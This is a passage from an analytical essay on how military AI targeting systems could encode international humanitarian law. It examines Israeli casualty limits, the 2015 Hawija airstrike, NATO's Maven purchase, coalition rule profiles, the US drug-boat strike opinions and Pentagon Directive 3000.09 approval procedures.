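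This arrangement has drawbacks. An officer who learns that a refusal is "only policy" may press harder for an exception, even though the policy may protect more civilians than the law does. And because the experts agreed on so little, the legal check could not do much more than require an individual judgement and stop the most extreme cases.

On 7 October, neither a system set to the pre-war limits nor a legal check would have restrained the high command for long. The system would have refused most attacks on junior fighters at home, but only until the afternoon's order changed the setting. A legal check that followed the Israeli military's reading would have accepted the fighters as targets, required an assessment of each strike and then relied on what the commander entered. One that followed the ICRC's guidance would also have checked whether each man had a continuous combat function. The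 military's own reading prevailed because nobody outside the military could stop a strike. Israel kept control of the limits despite American involvement. American officials warned of flaws in the military's methods, according to the Times, and +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels* reports that the military coordinated with them in real time about expected deaths in attacks on senior commanders.

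Merging the two checks would make a change like this almost impossible to interpret. Suppose engineers store a single casualty limit, and the system labels every strike above it unlawful. If a commander raises the limit from 5 to 20, the records will show the same entry whether or not the new limit is lawful. If the old limit was far stricter than the law, the commander has lawfully relaxed a policy, but anyone who reads the records will think the state has changed its view of what the law permits. If 20 deaths are excessive for the targets concerned, the commander has authorised unlawful attacks, but the records show a routine adjustment for which nobody had to give a legal reason.

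In November 2023 the Israeli military halved its limit of 20 for low-level targets. If 20 had been its reading of the law, the lower limit would imply that it now considered some of its October strikes unlawful. But it maintains that it obeyed the law throughout, which makes sense only if both limits were policy rather than readings of the law. Whether each strike was proportionate is a separate question, and most of the evidence of what the officers expected is in the military's own files.

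## The Hawija airstrike: allies who read the law differently

The Israeli military chose its own targets, estimated the harm and dropped the bombs. In a coalition, one state may choose the target and estimate the harm while another drops the bomb, so the crew that drops it may know the least about the target area.

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed warehouses in Hawija, a town in northern Iraq. Islamic State controlled the town and was using the warehouses to build armoured vehicles for suicide attacks. The bombs set off a large store of explosives, and the blast flattened the surrounding industrial zone and part of the nearest residential district. A US military summary, *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), lists 136 buildings destroyed and 127 severely damaged. A Dutch inquiry put the civilian death toll at 70 or more. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that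 did research in the town, counts at least 85. The public did not learn until 2019 that Dutch aircraft had carried out the attack.

### Who chose the target and who could check it

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, known as the Five Eyes, shared intelligence during the campaign. They selected and developed targets, then passed them to other partners to attack, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025). The released parts of the US Army's investigation, *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations*, show that American agencies vetted the Hawija site. The CIA agreed, based on four human sources, that Islamic State probably used it, but warned of possible harm to the adjacent neighbourhood. On 28 May a working group approved the target for further development.

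The Dutch also relied on the Americans to estimate civilian harm. Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reports that the Dutch agreed to the strike after American advice that civilian deaths were unlikely at night. They also moved the attack from 9 p.m. to midnight as a precaution.

The Dutch red card holder, an officer at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar, could have refused the Hawija strike. This officer had to check each proposed Dutch strike against humanitarian law and the Dutch rules of engagement. The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), the inquiry led by the former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager, found that the officer had neither a Dutch lawyer nor a Dutch intelligence officer for support. In October 2014 the defence minister, Jeanine Hennis, had told parliament that taking part in the coalition opened "all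 doors" to allied intelligence. That same month, a member of the Dutch staff in Qatar wrote that he had to take the damage calculation for a different strike on trust because he was not allowed to see it. The inquiry found his message only after it reopened the case, and described it in an addendum, Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026).

The Dutch had partly caused this problem themselves. American generals had explicitly asked partners to bring their own intelligence and to send experts to the meeting that matched countries with targets, so they could use the red card in time. Dutch military intelligence warned the chief of defence in October 2014 that the staff in Qatar could not properly weigh American intelligence. A better intelligence position would have required dozens of extra posts and several million euros, but the government had already fixed the size of the mission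 in a letter to parliament. Dutch intelligence staff did not start work at the centre until mid-2016.

The commission concluded that the civilians died because intelligence agencies had missed how much explosive the warehouses held. It also concluded that both militaries should have known that people lived in the industrial zone, and that the American commander knowingly took a risk because he gave great weight to stopping the car bombs. The Netherlands also took a risk by assigning so few staff to the centre. The chief of defence had assured MPs in 2014 that Dutch pilots would make a last check and could always abort, but Dutch News reports that the commission found the pilot had no say at Hawija.

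The US summary found that the strike complied with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. Victims who are suing the Dutch state argue that it was unlawful, according to NL Times. The commission's findings don't settle whether the strike was lawful, because proportionality depends on what the commander expected.

The strike could go wrong without the Dutch and the Americans disagreeing about targeting law, because a bomb factory is a military objective on any reading of it. A system designed to refuse unlawful attacks would have received a lawful target and an estimate of no civilian deaths. It would have allowed the attack whether it applied the Dutch rules, the Pentagon's manual or the ICRC's guidance.

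The outcome could have depended on how a system read Article 57's duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target. If a state may rely on a competent ally's checks, the strike could go ahead. A system that required the state to see the intelligence and the damage estimate for itself would have refused Hawija, and probably most of the planned strikes the Dutch flew before mid-2016. The Dutch government could have adopted this stricter reading for its own forces at any time, but it could not make the Americans share their files.

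### Caveats, common rules and the red card

Governments in a coalition often place restrictions, known as national caveats, on their own forces. The Dutch bombed Islamic State in Iraq from October 2014 but at first refused to do so in Syria, because the government's outside adviser on international law, André Nollkaemper, found no clear mandate there. The commission recounts that this baffled the Americans, and that Dutch military lawyers had to explain it to their American counterparts. The government lifted the caveat in January 2016, after new advice from Nollkaemper. The dispute was about whether states could use force in Syria at all, which falls under a separate body of law from the rules on targeting. But it shows that ministers in The Hague, acting on legal advice, could change the caveat without Washington's consent.

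Common rules of engagement apply to the whole force. In a NATO operation, the member governments approve them together, and each may set stricter rules for its own troops. Governments that disagree about whether the sources of an enemy's oil income are lawful targets can still approve the same text, as long as it refers only to "military objectives".

The red card applies to a single strike. A country can use it to keep its own aircraft from carrying out the strike, but it does little to stop the coalition, because the target stays on the list and another country's aircraft may strike it.

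### What Kosovo showed about vetoes

In 1999 NATO, which then had 19 members, bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force its troops out of Kosovo. Members could object to particular targets, and France often did. President Jacques Chirac later took credit for the bridges still standing in Belgrade.

The clearest legal disagreement was over the headquarters of Serbian state television, a real example of the broadcasting mast that manuals can classify either way. Human Rights Watch reported in 2000 that French objections had postponed the attack, and that France and the United States disagreed about whether the station was a legitimate target. NATO bombed it on 23 April 1999 and killed 16 people. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal considered the attack legally acceptable so far as it aimed at military communications, but doubted that propaganda alone could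 make a station a legitimate target. It recommended against an investigation.

The United States also planned missions for its stealth aircraft and cruise missiles outside NATO's channels, largely to protect military secrets, and the French defence ministry complained about this after the war. On 7 May an American B-2 stealth bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had proposed a Yugoslav arms agency as the target and located it at the wrong address. This was another error of fact, but allies have less chance to catch such errors when missions are planned separately. A powerful member could bypass a shared AI system with strict encoded rules in the same way, by using its own system to plan strikes that the shared one refused.

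### NATO buys Maven

NATO now has shared software of this general kind. On 25 March 2025 its communications agency, NCIA, completed the purchase of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reports that American commands around the world already used Maven heavily. By August the system was in place across Allied Command Operations (NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System*, 2025). The Defense Post's *NATO Finalizes Rapid Procurement of AI Warfighting Platform* lists its uses as targeting, planning and combining intelligence.

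These descriptions don't cover whether a member state can give its own officers different legal settings, whether the software screens targets on legal grounds, or who approves an update. Vice Admiral Morley, quoted by Janes, wanted AI to improve decisions under clear constraints and urged care over how data enters and leaves the system. His advice is sensible but leaves open whose constraints would apply. Palantir developed and installed the software, so a government that wanted it to apply its own reading of the law would presumably need the company's engineers as well as NATO's agreement.

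A coalition member might not need a legal filter if its own lawyer examines every target, but Hawija shows that it can't assume the lawyer will be there. Shared software could give every partner the same file, including the damage estimate. Or it could show Dutch users only that a target was approved and withhold the intelligence behind the approval, which would repeat the problem of 2015 at greater speed.

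### Who answers for helping

A state is responsible for unlawful attacks by its own forces, whoever proposed the target and whether or not software was involved. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) argues that the state stays responsible through the commander who authorises the weapon's use. She also notes a dispute over whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target breaches the rule of distinction, and finds modest support in case law for the view that it doesn't. That view might give a defence to a state that struck on an ally's bad intelligence, but not to one that knew all the facts and adopted the wrong reading of the law.

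A state that helps another commit an unlawful act is also responsible if it knew the circumstances and the act would have been unlawful had the helper committed it. The usual authority is Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body, completed in 2001. Lawyers disagree about how much the assisting state must know and whether it must also intend to help the breach. People who plan attacks have their own duties under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I.

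The second condition matters when allies have joined different treaties. If a Dutch pilot broke a provision of the Protocol that is not also customary law, the United States would not be responsible under Article 16 for helping, since the provision doesn't bind it. But where a rule binds both allies and they read it differently, a court would apply the reading it thought correct, so encoding the looser reading protects nobody if that reading is wrong.

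Some lawyers would go further. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to "ensure respect" for their rules, and the ICRC takes this to include using influence over partners. The United States does not accept that as a legal duty.

### One depot, four configurations

In this invented case, state A leads a coalition and nominates an armed group's fuel depot as a target. The group sells all the fuel to civilians and pays its fighters from the proceeds. Staff from state B assess the depot using software that B supplies, and state C has aircraft nearby. A accepts war-sustaining objects as targets within the limits O'Connor set out, and the depot falls within those limits, but B and C regard it as civilian. State D, another partner, shares A's reading and could have aircraft there tomorrow.

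| Configuration | What B's software does | Who can refuse | Who may answer for assistance if the attack is unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest partner's reading for all | Blocks the depot | The system, for every partner | Nobody, unless A attacks on its own and others help |
| Lead nation's reading for all | Passes the depot as a military objective | C's red card holder, by hand | A and B, if C attacks |
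| National profiles | Blocks it for B and C, passes it for A and D | Each state, for its own forces | A and B, if D attacks; C too, if it supports D |
| Common core with national additions | Applies the shared rules, then C's own block | All states through the core, and each through its additions | As with national profiles, but with a fuller record of who knew what |

The strictest reading protects the most civilians, and no partner has to worry about assisting an attack it considers illegal. However, no partner is likely to be strictest on every question. Of 100 proposed targets, B might reject 20 because they only earn money, and C might reject 15 because it counts later deaths from lost power or water. If 5 are on both lists, a system that takes the strictest answer to each question blocks 30, more than either state would block alone. A new member with an unusual reading could stop everyone's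 attacks on a whole class of target. A would be tempted to go outside the system, as the United States did for part of the Kosovo campaign.

If the system applies the lead nation's reading, B's software labels a depot a "military objective" and sends the target to C, whose red card holder has to notice that the depot is not one under C's own manual. An officer with a lawyer and the full file might well notice, but one in the position of the Dutch officer in 2015 might not, and C would still be responsible for the attack. This arrangement is the simplest to build and update, but it lets A change overnight the rules that C's staff work with.

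If the designers attached national profiles to aircraft, the software would automatically block C's aircraft from being assigned to the depot, whoever did the planning. The block might appear only late in the process, but if the profiles were attached to users instead, a planner from A could assign C's aircraft without triggering C's rules. The coalition against Islamic State developed its targets before it matched them with countries, so for most of that time the software could not have determined whose profile to apply. It could run all the profiles from the start and show where the results differ.

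Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose something comparable, mainly for businesses. Each AI agent would carry a digital legal instrument that brings in the law applicable to each act and checks it when the agent acts. They list defence use as a limit of their design and testing as an open question. Even a perfect version would need C to supply its reading of Article 52.

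A common core would contain only the rules all the partners accept, such as the protection of working hospitals, and each state would add its own rules on disputed matters. Every partner would have to agree to change the core, so it would probably change slowly. The depot would fall outside the core. But states that disagree about oil revenue could still agree on procedure, and require the software to show every striking state the damage estimate and the date of the last intelligence. That would have been more useful to the Dutch in 2015 than any definition of a military objective. The Dutch government has since begun to seek letters of intent from its regular partners, which Just Security describes as a way to settle, before a coalition forms, matters such as the reporting of civilian casualties.

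### Passing the target to the loosest partner

National profiles keep C out of an attack it considers unlawful, but they may not protect the people at the depot. Once C's profile rules out its aircraft, a planner can filter partners by who is allowed to attack and choose D. If A accepts all 100 proposed targets and either A or D can reach them, the coalition can still attack all of them despite B's and C's objections. In practice, the coalition applies the loosest reading of the law held by any member able to carry out the attack. Coalitions can already reassign targets like this. Software could do it in a second, whereas a planner now has to ask around, and an awkward conversation sometimes makes people reconsider.

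Supporters of national profiles can reply that D is entitled to its own reading of the law, and that C never had a right to control D's air force. This is a fair answer when the disagreement is purely legal, but not when C has refused because of something it knows, such as that families have moved into the depot's offices. D needs that information under any reading. If the software passes on the target but not the reason for C's refusal, D may attack based on information that C knew was out of date.

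A rule in the common core could therefore require allies to pass on each refusal with the file and say whether it rests on fact, law or policy. If it rested on new facts, no ally could attack until staff had checked them. D's lawyer would have to record an answer to any legal objection. A policy objection would bind only C.

C would also need its own rule about indirect help. If C's profile blocks the depot as civilian but C's tanker aircraft refuel D's bombers on the way there, C has still assisted an attack it refused to carry out itself. The log would be strong evidence that C knew the circumstances. B has the same difficulty, since its staff assessed a depot that is protected under B's own reading of the law. A government worried about liability might withdraw its help, or it might ask the engineers to stop the software from classifying other countries' targets.

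## The drug-boat opinions: a government changes its reading

A coalition must persuade several governments to change a shared rule, but one government can change its own reading of the law with a single signed opinion, as the United States did in secret in 2025.

On 2 September 2025, US forces destroyed a speedboat in the Caribbean. President Trump said the strike killed 11 people who were smuggling drugs for Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. American authorities had long treated smuggling at sea as a crime, stopping boats and arresting their crews. By 30 September 2026, the military had killed at least 234 people in 70 strikes in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo*. Officials called the dead "narco-terrorists", but the outlet reports that some were fishermen or others with little or no part in the drug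 trade.

Outside armed conflict, a state may kill a suspect only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life. To defend the strikes under humanitarian law, the administration had to show that an armed conflict existed and that a boat carrying cocaine was a lawful target in it.

### The order, the strike and the signature

Engelmayer (2026), a federal judge in New York, sets out the sequence of events in *Opinion & Order*, a ruling in a lawsuit over the secrecy of the legal advice. On 25 July 2025 Trump authorised the Pentagon to use force against foreign criminal groups designated as terrorist organisations. On 5 August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered lethal strikes on suspected drug boats, reportedly without requiring forces to identify anyone on board. The first strike was on 2 September. Three days later the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which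 advises the president and government agencies on the law, issued its memorandum on the operation.

These dates don't prove that the administration acted first and consulted its lawyers later. In *Declaration of Ryan Watzel*, Watzel (2026), a senior OLC lawyer, stated under oath that OLC had given the advice several weeks earlier, at a meeting with lawyers from the White House and three agencies. But officials told The Intercept, for *Secret Boat Strike Memo Justifies Killings*, that senior government lawyers had questioned the strikes long before they began. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, told the outlet that the opinion was "legal backfilling" for a decision already made. OLC may well have advised early while knowing which answer the White House wanted.

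### What outsiders know of the secret opinion

The Justice Department has not released the September memorandum. Engelmayer ruled on 30 September 2026 that neither attorney-client privilege nor the privilege for internal deliberations protected it, but he did not decide whether the president's privilege for confidential advice did. In late October he gave the government fourteen days to tell him in confidence who had read it, as ABC Color's *Un juez de EE.UU. exige aclarar quién accedió al informe* (2026) reported. In early December he was still considering the president's privilege, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One*.

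Members of Congress have been able to read the memorandum in a secure room since November 2025. The public knows its reasoning only from them and from officials, many of them anonymous, so every detail is provisional. The Intercept's sources said that OLC treats the drugs as military objectives because selling them earns money for cartels at war with the United States. Under this theory, the people aboard are civilians, and their deaths are incidental harm that a commander must weigh against the military advantage. Firstpost's *Is Trump's word the law in US?* relays a report that OLC relied on Trump's own assertion that an armed conflict exists.

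This is the argument the Pentagon used for Islamic State's oil trucks, applied to cocaine. Trump has given a different explanation in public, saying that each boat carries enough drugs to kill 25,000 Americans. Even if that were true, it would not make the cargo a military objective under Article 52, because harm to drug users does not contribute to the cartels' military action.

The targeting rules may not match the reported theory either. General Dan Caine told senators that a classified order lists the criteria for a valid target, according to testimony the U.S. government (2026) quoted in a court filing. Senator Tim Kaine has said that when officials briefed Congress on those criteria, they did not list drugs on board as one of them. If he is right, forces could attack a boat with no drugs to sell, which the revenue argument would not cover.

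The theory can also lead a planner to overlook the people in the water. The first strike on 2 September left two survivors clinging to the wreck, and US forces killed them with another strike, as press reports revealed that November. The White House said the later strike was meant to make sure the boat was destroyed. A planner who treats the cargo as the target may think that whatever is still afloat can be attacked. But the law forbids attacks on shipwrecked people, and the Pentagon's manual uses an order to fire on them as an example of a clearly illegal order. A system that checked only whether cargo remained could have approved the later strike.

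### From incidental deaths to targets

Another OLC memorandum, dated 23 December 2025, is public with redactions. OLC wrote it to justify the operation in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. In a passage defending the boat strikes, OLC wrote that the law permits the death of civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, "such as by assisting in war-sustaining activities".

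On that reading, forces could aim at the crew themselves. Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers* notes that the same passage calls the people on the boats "members of non-state armed groups", which would make them targets for their membership, whatever they were doing. The government has thus given three grounds for killing the same crew, across the press accounts and the published text.

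Schmitt and Trumbull responded to the December passage in Just Security, arguing that OLC took an American rule about objects and applied it to people. Article 52 governs whether a force may destroy a cargo, while a person loses protection only through status or conduct. OLC cited no authority for its claim, and Schmitt and Trumbull knew of no part of the US government that had publicly made it before.

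Their best evidence comes from the ICRC's critics. Even the experts who withdrew their names from its guidance, such as Schmitt, agreed that people who work in an ammunition factory or drive ammunition from the factory to a port do not take a direct part in hostilities. If making shells isn't direct participation, earning money that might later buy shells is even less likely to be. The leaflets that warned Islamic State's oil-truck drivers support the same conclusion.

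Schmitt and Trumbull add that American forces depend on civilian contractors for logistics, intelligence and security. An enemy that adopted OLC's sentence could claim the right to kill many of them.

### The best defence of the administration

A defence of the December sentence could start from the Pentagon's broad definition of direct participation, which covers some acts that help an enemy to "sustain combat operations". Under the Pentagon's manual, commanders should also consider how important an activity is to the enemy's war effort. If a cartel is fighting the United States and uses drug money to pay its gunmen, a crew delivering the drugs arguably helps to sustain the fighting. The ICRC's narrower test doesn't bind the United States, and an armed group can use the same people to smuggle and to fight.

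The phrase "combat operations" is hard to apply to cocaine, which can support a particular operation only after it has been sold and someone has spent the proceeds on weapons. Membership of an armed group would be a stronger basis, but only with evidence that the group is organised for fighting and that each person aboard belongs to it.

The administration's position is easier to defend if it keeps to the theory in the press accounts, which doesn't depend on the December sentence. The Pentagon's view of war-sustaining objects already extends to narcotics. A lawyer who accepts that view, and also accepts that there is a war with the cartels, could treat the cocaine as a target and the crew as civilians at risk.

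The government's argument depends on there being an armed conflict. An armed conflict with a non-state group normally requires organised forces and violence well beyond ordinary crime. Rebecca Ingber, a former State Department lawyer, told The Intercept that she had seen no evidence of an armed attack on the United States or of organised groups fighting it. Selling drugs is not a military attack on the people who buy them, even though drugs kill many people.

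The limits O'Connor set for the Pentagon in 2016 also count against the strikes. Islamic State sold oil largely to pay for a war, whereas cartels that fight do so mostly to protect their business. A cartel can probably replace a lost load, so sinking one boat may offer no "definite" advantage.

### Why officers follow OLC

OLC exercises the attorney general's authority to advise the government on the law. Watzel explained that by "custom and practice" agencies follow OLC's advice on what they may lawfully do, though they decide whether to do it. Following the same advice gives the government a single legal position and stops each agency from choosing the reading it likes best.

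Executive Order 14215, which Trump signed on 18 February 2025, put a stronger version of the custom in writing. Under section 7, the president's and the attorney general's opinions on questions of law are "controlling on all employees" in their official duties. No employee may advance a contrary interpretation as the position of the United States without permission. According to Just Security's second analysis, OLC repeatedly left the decisive findings in the Maduro memorandum to the president and concluded only that he could make them. In *This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'*, Maurer (2026) blamed lawyers' motivation to "get to yes".

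In the secrecy case, the U.S. government (2026) argued that the September memorandum was advice that did not bind the president. Engelmayer found that the Pentagon had nevertheless adopted it as "working law", the rules an agency actually applies. Caine had testified that commanders were "rigorously following that legal opinion". These positions are compatible because the president may disregard OLC's advice, but the officers under him are expected to follow it.

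Those officers may never have seen the opinion. ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026) quotes Engelmayer as observing that a commander could follow the opinion without having read it, if someone had passed on its main conclusions. Engineers building a system that can refuse orders would probably be in the same position. They might receive a list of permitted targets with no way to check it against the opinion. The government also has a reason to keep the opinion from them, because its claim of privilege depends on few people having read it.

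An OLC opinion also affects whether anyone will face trial. The Justice Department told The Intercept that service members who carry out the strikes are obeying lawful orders and are not subject to prosecution. Ingber replied that legal advice doesn't itself confer immunity, but that good-faith reliance on it would be a "significant hurdle" for a prosecutor.

### Military lawyers may object but cannot veto

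The Army, Navy and Air Force each have a judge advocate general, who heads the service's uniformed lawyers. Federal statutes forbid any Defense Department officer or employee from interfering with a judge advocate general's ability to give independent advice to the service's leaders. The same protection covers lawyers who advise commanders in the field.

The statutes protect the advice but don't require a commander to follow it. They also restrict only the Defense Department, so they don't stop OLC, which is part of the Justice Department, from issuing an opinion that military lawyers consider wrong. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so a military lawyer may presumably still tell a commander in confidence that OLC is wrong. But the commander could not then present the lawyer's view as the government's.

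In November 2025 NBC News reported such a disagreement. Its sources said that the senior lawyer at US Southern Command, which oversees the strikes, warned in August that they could amount to extrajudicial killings, and that more senior officials, including OLC's lawyers, overruled him. The Pentagon denied that its lawyers had raised concerns. If the report is accurate, the lawyer was able to give his advice, as the statutes guarantee, but it made no difference to the operation.

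Hegseth had already dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025. He sought nominees to lead the legal corps of all three services and said he didn't want lawyers to be roadblocks to the president's orders. A month later, the Guardian reported that he planned to retrain military lawyers to give commanders more permissive advice. The dismissals came six months before the boat strikes, so they cannot have been punishment for objecting to them, but they could have led other military lawyers to expect punishment if they objected.

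### The interrogation memoranda of 2002

OLC had secretly loosened wartime restraints before. In a January 2002 memorandum quoted by The Intercept, OLC concluded that customary international law does not bind the president "or restrict the actions of the United States military". In August 2002 it advised the White House that physical pain amounted to torture under the criminal statute only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure. In March 2003 it sent the Pentagon a similar opinion on military interrogations. Senior military lawyers objected in writing, but the Pentagon's leaders treated OLC's view as binding.

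The correction came from Jack Goldsmith, who took charge of OLC in October 2003. That December he told the Pentagon to stop relying on the March opinion, and in June 2004 he withdrew the August 2002 memorandum, shortly after it leaked. Congress passed the ban on interference with military lawyers later that year. But in 2005 OLC again approved harsh techniques for the CIA, and the government did not abandon those opinions until 2009.

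These memoranda concerned prisoners rather than targets, but they show how long a mistaken opinion can last when few people are allowed to read it. A system bound to the government's current opinion would have adopted OLC's definition of torture in August 2002 and kept it for almost two years. The military lawyers' objections would not have changed the system's rule, because they were not the government's opinion.

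### One boat before and after the opinion

Suppose a boat with four people aboard is carrying cocaine for a group on the administration's list. Nobody is shooting, and a coast guard ship could stop the boat. One refusing system follows the government's current legal opinion. The other still follows the Pentagon's 2023 manual and applies the ordinary test for whether an armed conflict exists. The table is based on the assumption that press accounts of the September memorandum are accurate.

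| Date | Legal position of the government | System following the current opinion | System keeping the manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | Smuggling is a crime | Refuse | Refuse |
| 2 September 2025 | OLC has advised orally but not signed | Allow only if oral advice counts | Refuse |
| 6 September 2025 | The memorandum treats the cargo as a target | Allow if the commander judges four deaths proportionate | Refuse |
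| 24 December 2025 | OLC has written that helping a war-sustaining activity is direct participation | Allow, perhaps without counting the four | Refuse |

The second row depends on what the designers mean by an opinion. If they require a signed document, the system blocks the first strike but allows one four days later on the same boat, with the same intelligence. If they accept oral advice, someone can loosen the rule by reporting what was said at a meeting, and leave an investigator almost no written record.

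The last row raises a different question, which is whether OLC's sentence about civilians changed the rule for boats. Somebody would have to decide, because the sentence was an aside in an opinion about Maduro. The decision could have a large effect on the records. By the end of September 2026, the campaign had killed 234 people in 70 strikes, or about 3.3 per strike. If the crews are civilians, an honest account of incidental harm has to include them. If they are direct participants or members of an armed group, the same account could show no civilian deaths.

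The system that keeps using the manual can refuse firmly only because it determines for itself whether there is an armed conflict. A simpler design might let headquarters enter "armed conflict: yes" as a routine input. The system could then no longer refuse on the ground that smuggling is a crime. It might accept the cocaine as a war-sustaining object, as the manual did in Afghanistan, and then assess whether four civilian deaths were excessive and whether forces could stop the boat instead. It might still refuse if it had O'Connor's limits built in, because the cartel could easily replace the load, but otherwise that one entry would bring its reading close to the September opinion.

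### Correcting the law or escaping it

There are good reasons to let a government change the rules its military AI systems apply. Laws and legal opinions contain mistakes that often only those who wrote them can correct. A system fixed to the Pentagon's 2015 manual would have missed the presumption of civilian status added in 2023. To correct OLC's opinions, Goldsmith used the same power his predecessors had used to write them. An elected government also has a better claim than a software company to decide how its forces read the law, and it may face an enemy that no earlier manual anticipated.

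But the boat strikes show that a legal restraint does little if the official it restrains can rewrite it. Trump ordered the use of force and asserted that a war existed, and his own Justice Department supplied the legal reading. Congress could read the opinion but not amend it. One senator called it "broad enough to authorize just about anything", according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*. A system bound to the current opinion would have delayed the campaign by a few days at most, then labelled each strike lawful, which might reassure an officer who had doubts.

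A human lawyer who thinks an opinion is wrong can argue, put the objection on file or resign. Software updated with the new rule does none of this unless its designers provide for it. They could at least have the software apply a change immediately if it protected more people, as the 2023 presumption did, and delay it if it exposed more people to attack. The delay would last until a lawyer had read the full opinion and recorded a view. That lawyer would have to be someone the officials behind the operation could not dismiss, and the software change would still need any other approval it required.

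Waiting would have done little harm in the Caribbean, where the coast guard could have gone on stopping boats. During an invasion, a delay could get people killed, so a government would want an exception for emergencies. The Trump administration already describes drug smuggling as an attack on the country and would very likely have used the exception. A reviewer would also be hard to find. Military lawyers know the subject best, but Hegseth has shown that a defence secretary can replace their leaders. A court might take a year to reach the question.

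If a government would not accept a delay, the designers could run the previous rule alongside the new one and show the commander both results. On 2 September 2025, the screen would have shown that the strike was unlawful under the rule in force that spring. The commander would still have had the defence secretary's order and OLC's advice that the strike was lawful.

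## Directive 3000.09 and weapons reviews: approving a changed rule

When a government changes its reading of the law, someone has to approve the change in each weapon that applies it. For weapons that choose their own targets, the Pentagon's written procedure is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It replaced a 2012 version, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered another update.

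### Who signs for an autonomous weapon

The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has chosen, individually or as a specific group, such as a particular column of tanks. A drone sent to find any tank of a given model is therefore autonomous, even if a person chose the model.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. For the first approval, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The Pentagon's general counsel coordinates on the legal review but does not decide whether to approve the weapon. The three officials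 verify that the review is complete.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects rather than people. A Patriot battery in auto-fire mode, intercepting missiles aimed at an air base, would probably be exempt.

The directive doesn't cover software that isn't a weapon system, so a program that only proposes targets falls outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for treating software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The Minab strike supports this argument, since the error was in the target data, not the missile. But a very broad definition could require three busy Pentagon officials to approve changes as small as a map correction.

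Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to fool it. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask the operator. These tests compare the weapon's behaviour with the commander's intentions, so a drone that reliably destroys fuel tankers can pass if the commander wanted to destroy tankers. Lawyers decide in the legal review whether a tanker is a lawful target. They apply the government's own reading of the law, which an OLC opinion can change without any change to the directive.

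The armed services must also monitor weapons in use for changes that call for more testing. Without this monitoring, nobody will notice that a weapon needs another review. The services may not always do it well. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring them after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the survey asked about a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not the directive.

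In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review at the request of any official who takes part in it. The waiver clause doesn't mention the services' separate duty to carry out legal reviews, so that duty presumably remains.

The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and the 2025 act requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act added a requirement to give notice of waivers and extended the reports to cover legal reviews, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

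The public learns much less than the committees. In 2023 an official told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon could not comment on any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*). The outlet's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still describes the department as "largely unforthcoming". Outsiders therefore can't tell how many weapons officials have approved, rejected or exempted.

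### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state chooses its own review procedure and doesn't have to publish its reviews. The United States is not bound by the article but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974.

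In Sweden, defence authorities submit weapons projects to a government-appointed delegation that includes specialists in law, medicine and weapons technology. If a project falls short, the delegation can call for a redesign, an alternative weapon or limits on how the forces use it. For an autonomous weapon, such limits could become encoded rules, for example a ban on attacking vehicles inside towns. Britain assigns these reviews to uniformed lawyers in the defence ministry and does not publish their findings.

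Reviewers have traditionally examined the weapon itself, for instance whether soldiers can aim it accurately enough, and left the choice of target to the commander. The design of an autonomous weapon already includes part of that choice. Swedish and American reviewers could agree that a drone is accurate but disagree about whether its target list may include an oil tanker whose only value to the enemy is the money it earns.

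### When an update needs a new review

The directive requires a new senior review when a modified weapon falls outside the scope of the earlier approval and differs "substantially" from the approved weapon in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures. The directive sets no threshold for "substantially". Its separate requirement for legal reviews of modifications does not use that word, so a change too small to require a new senior review may still need a legal review.

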